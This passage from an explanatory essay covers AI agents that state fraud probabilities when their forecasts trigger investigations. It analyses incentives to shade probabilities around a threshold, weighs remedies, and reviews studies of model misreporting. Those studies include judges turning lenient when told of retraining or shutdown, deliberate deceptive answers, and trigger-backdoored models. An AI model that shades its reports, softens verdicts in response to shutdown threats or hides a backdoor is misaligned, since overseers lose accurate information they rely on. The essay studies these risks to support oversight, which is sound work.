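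Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the forecaster knows how its forecast affects the outcome and chooses the forecast with the best expected score. They prove that, under mild conditions, the forecast it chooses is almost never an honest one between 0% and 100%. With the Brier score, the gap between the stated and actual probability is at most the strength of the influence times the distance of the stated probability from 50%. In the example, this limit is a fifth of 40 points, or 8 points, which equals the gap.

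For yes-or-no questions, they show that other scoring rules can make the gap arbitrarily small if the influence is limited, but these rules make accuracy enormously more important at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no rule can make the gap arbitrarily small, which is a drawback for an agent that has to divide its probability among fraud, error and an innocent explanation.

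A developer can avoid this problem by training the agent on files that investigators settled before it saw them. The agent's forecasts can't affect those outcomes, so training can't reward it for influencing them. A company should also ask the agent for the probability of the fraud itself, and use the auditor's finding only to score that probability. The company would then have to treat a file that nobody examined as unresolved, not innocent.

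### Remedies and their costs

A company could keep the threshold secret. Suppose an agent values an investigation at 0.01 and thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Overstating by d raises the chance of an investigation by d, which is worth 0.01d, but adds d² to the agent's expected Brier score. The best d is 0.005, so the agent overstates its probability for every file by half a percentage point instead of overstating some by up to ten points. If the agent knows the threshold is between 40% and 60%, it overstates beliefs in that range by about 2.5 points.

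If the company keeps its threshold secret, suppliers can't check whether it followed its own rule in their case, and an agent that sees which of its reports lead to investigations can work out the threshold. Secrecy also doesn't help the company score files that it never investigates. The company could solve that by drawing a new threshold at random for each file, because every file with a stated probability above zero would then have some chance of investigation. But with thresholds spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the company would ignore one in ten suppliers rated at 90%.

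Uncertainty about other people's reports can sometimes replace random decisions. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) describes a system in which people report at the same time without seeing each other's reports, so no one can tell which decision will follow. A company could combine reports from several agents in the same way, but copies of the same model might predict each other's answers too well for this to work.

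The company could also have one agent state the probability, reward it only for accuracy, and have another agent decide what to do. But Boutilier's expert also leaves the decision to someone else and still has a reason to mislead them. Separation works better if the first agent doesn't know how its probability will be used. However, it then can't tailor its work to the decision, for example by looking harder for innocent explanations when someone could lose their job over an accusation.

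Hudson proposes making forecasters compete in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024). At least two forecasters predict the result of each action, their scores add up to a constant, and the company acts on the most favorable prediction. A predictable action helps every forecaster equally, so none of them gains by steering the company toward it. The company has to pay for more than one forecaster, and the forecasters must compete with each other, which copies of one model may not do.

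Investigating a random sample of suppliers given a low probability of wrongdoing also shows whether those probabilities are accurate. *Replication Markets* (2020), about a project that used betting to predict which scientific findings would hold up, describes how this can work. Each study might have the same 5% chance of a replication attempt, with payoffs on the selected studies multiplied by 20.

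In the earlier example, this remedy would more than double the company's work. Agent B rated 40 files as suspicious and gave 1% to the other 960, of which 8 were guilty. Checking a random 5% of those 960 would add 48 investigations to the original 40. The company would have about a two-thirds chance of finding no guilty files among the 48. If it found one, that file would count as 20, so the score would be very noisy. The company could do quicker checks, but those might miss the fraud and make the outcomes unreliable.

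*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists another option, scoring forecasts on a proxy that becomes known whatever the organization decides. For suppliers, the proxy might be whether the business is still operating a year later. Every file would get a score, but an agent could learn to predict business failures instead of fraud.

### Do current models misreport in this way?

An agent misreports strategically when it states a number that differs from its belief because of what the number will cause. Ordinary miscalibration occurs when the agent's belief is wrong or the agent translates it into a number badly. Either problem can lead an agent to state 50% for cases where the fraud rate is 40%. If the company compensates by raising its investigation threshold to 60%, a miscalibrated agent will keep stating 50%, while a strategic agent may start stating 60%.

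*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) suggests that capable models' stated probabilities usually agree with their decisions. Smolin and Wilder gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, games of Werewolf, and predicting results of social science experiments. They asked 16 questions about each case, some requesting a probability and others a decision, such as whether to vote out a player. Some of the decision questions specified a threshold, the odds of a bet, or how bad mistakes would be.

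Smolin and Wilder then used each model's answers to the probability questions to estimate a single underlying belief for each case, and used that belief to predict the model's decisions. They also used the decisions to predict the answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less consistent.

This is evidence against a large gap between the probabilities capable models state and those that guide their choices. But the decisions were hypothetical, so the models had little reason to distort their stated probabilities. The method could also miss a model that distorted its probabilities and decisions in the same direction.

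Telling a model about the consequences of its verdicts can change them. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three models judge whether 1,520 responses from other models were safe. In some runs, an added sentence told the judge that low scores would get the evaluated model retrained or permanently shut down, or that high scores would get it released to millions of users. In 58 of 72 comparisons, the judges were at least as lenient with the sentence as without it. The largest shift was in DeepSeek-R1, which called 33.1% of a set of borderline responses unsafe without the sentence and 23.3% with it. Its written reasoning never mentioned the consequences.

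The pattern doesn't look strategic, however. The largest shift came when leniency would release a possibly unsafe model to the public, a case in which Gupta and colleagues had expected the judges to be stricter. They had also expected the threat of permanent shutdown to produce the most leniency, but all three judges were more lenient on those borderline responses when the threat was retraining. Because the judges gave verdicts rather than probabilities, the experiment can't show whether the added sentence changed their beliefs or their thresholds. Either way, a company has a good reason not to tell an agent what its stated probability will trigger.

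Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, measured how much two kinds of stated confidence can differ. They asked models to rate how likely their answer was to be correct, and how firmly they could defend it if challenged, which they called "belief" and "commitment" respectively. In some runs, they told the models to give a false answer.

When the researchers told Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to make a false answer seem honest, its deceptive answers on one set of ethical dilemmas averaged 0.44 for commitment (how firmly it would defend the answer) and 0.07 for belief (the probability it gave that the answer was true). When they also told it to express maximum certainty, commitment rose to 0.85, but belief remained low, at 0.05. Belief was also low when the researchers showed Qwen the same answers in a new conversation without the instruction to deceive.

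Qwen sometimes gave deceptive answers without being told to lie. On two sets of such cases, low belief distinguished these answers from its others with AUCs of 0.88 and 0.86, compared with 0.73 and 0.72 for low commitment. This supports asking an agent how likely fraud is rather than how strongly it stands by its accusation.

The belief ratings can also fail. Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to answer factual questions falsely whenever the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. Two of these models rated their belief in their false answers at 0.84 and 0.87 on average. Asad and colleagues caution that the ratings are only reports and may not match any belief inside the model. The ratings also concern the models' own answers, and the models had no stake in the consequences of their ratings.

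None of these experiments gave a model both a threshold and a reason to care which side of it a suspicion fell on. Researchers could test for shading by showing an agent the same file several times and changing only the threshold. An agent that believes the probability is 40% and values an investigation at slightly more than 0.01 would state 40% if the threshold was 30%, 50% if it was 50%, and 40% if it was 70%. An agent that always overstates by 15 points would state 55% each time.

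A model's stated probability might also drift toward any number in its prompt. To rule this out, the researchers could run a second version in which the threshold determines only which folder the file goes into. Drift should appear in both versions, but shading should appear only in the one where reaching the threshold triggers an investigation. An unusual threshold such as 47% would also help, because models often write 50% regardless of the threshold.
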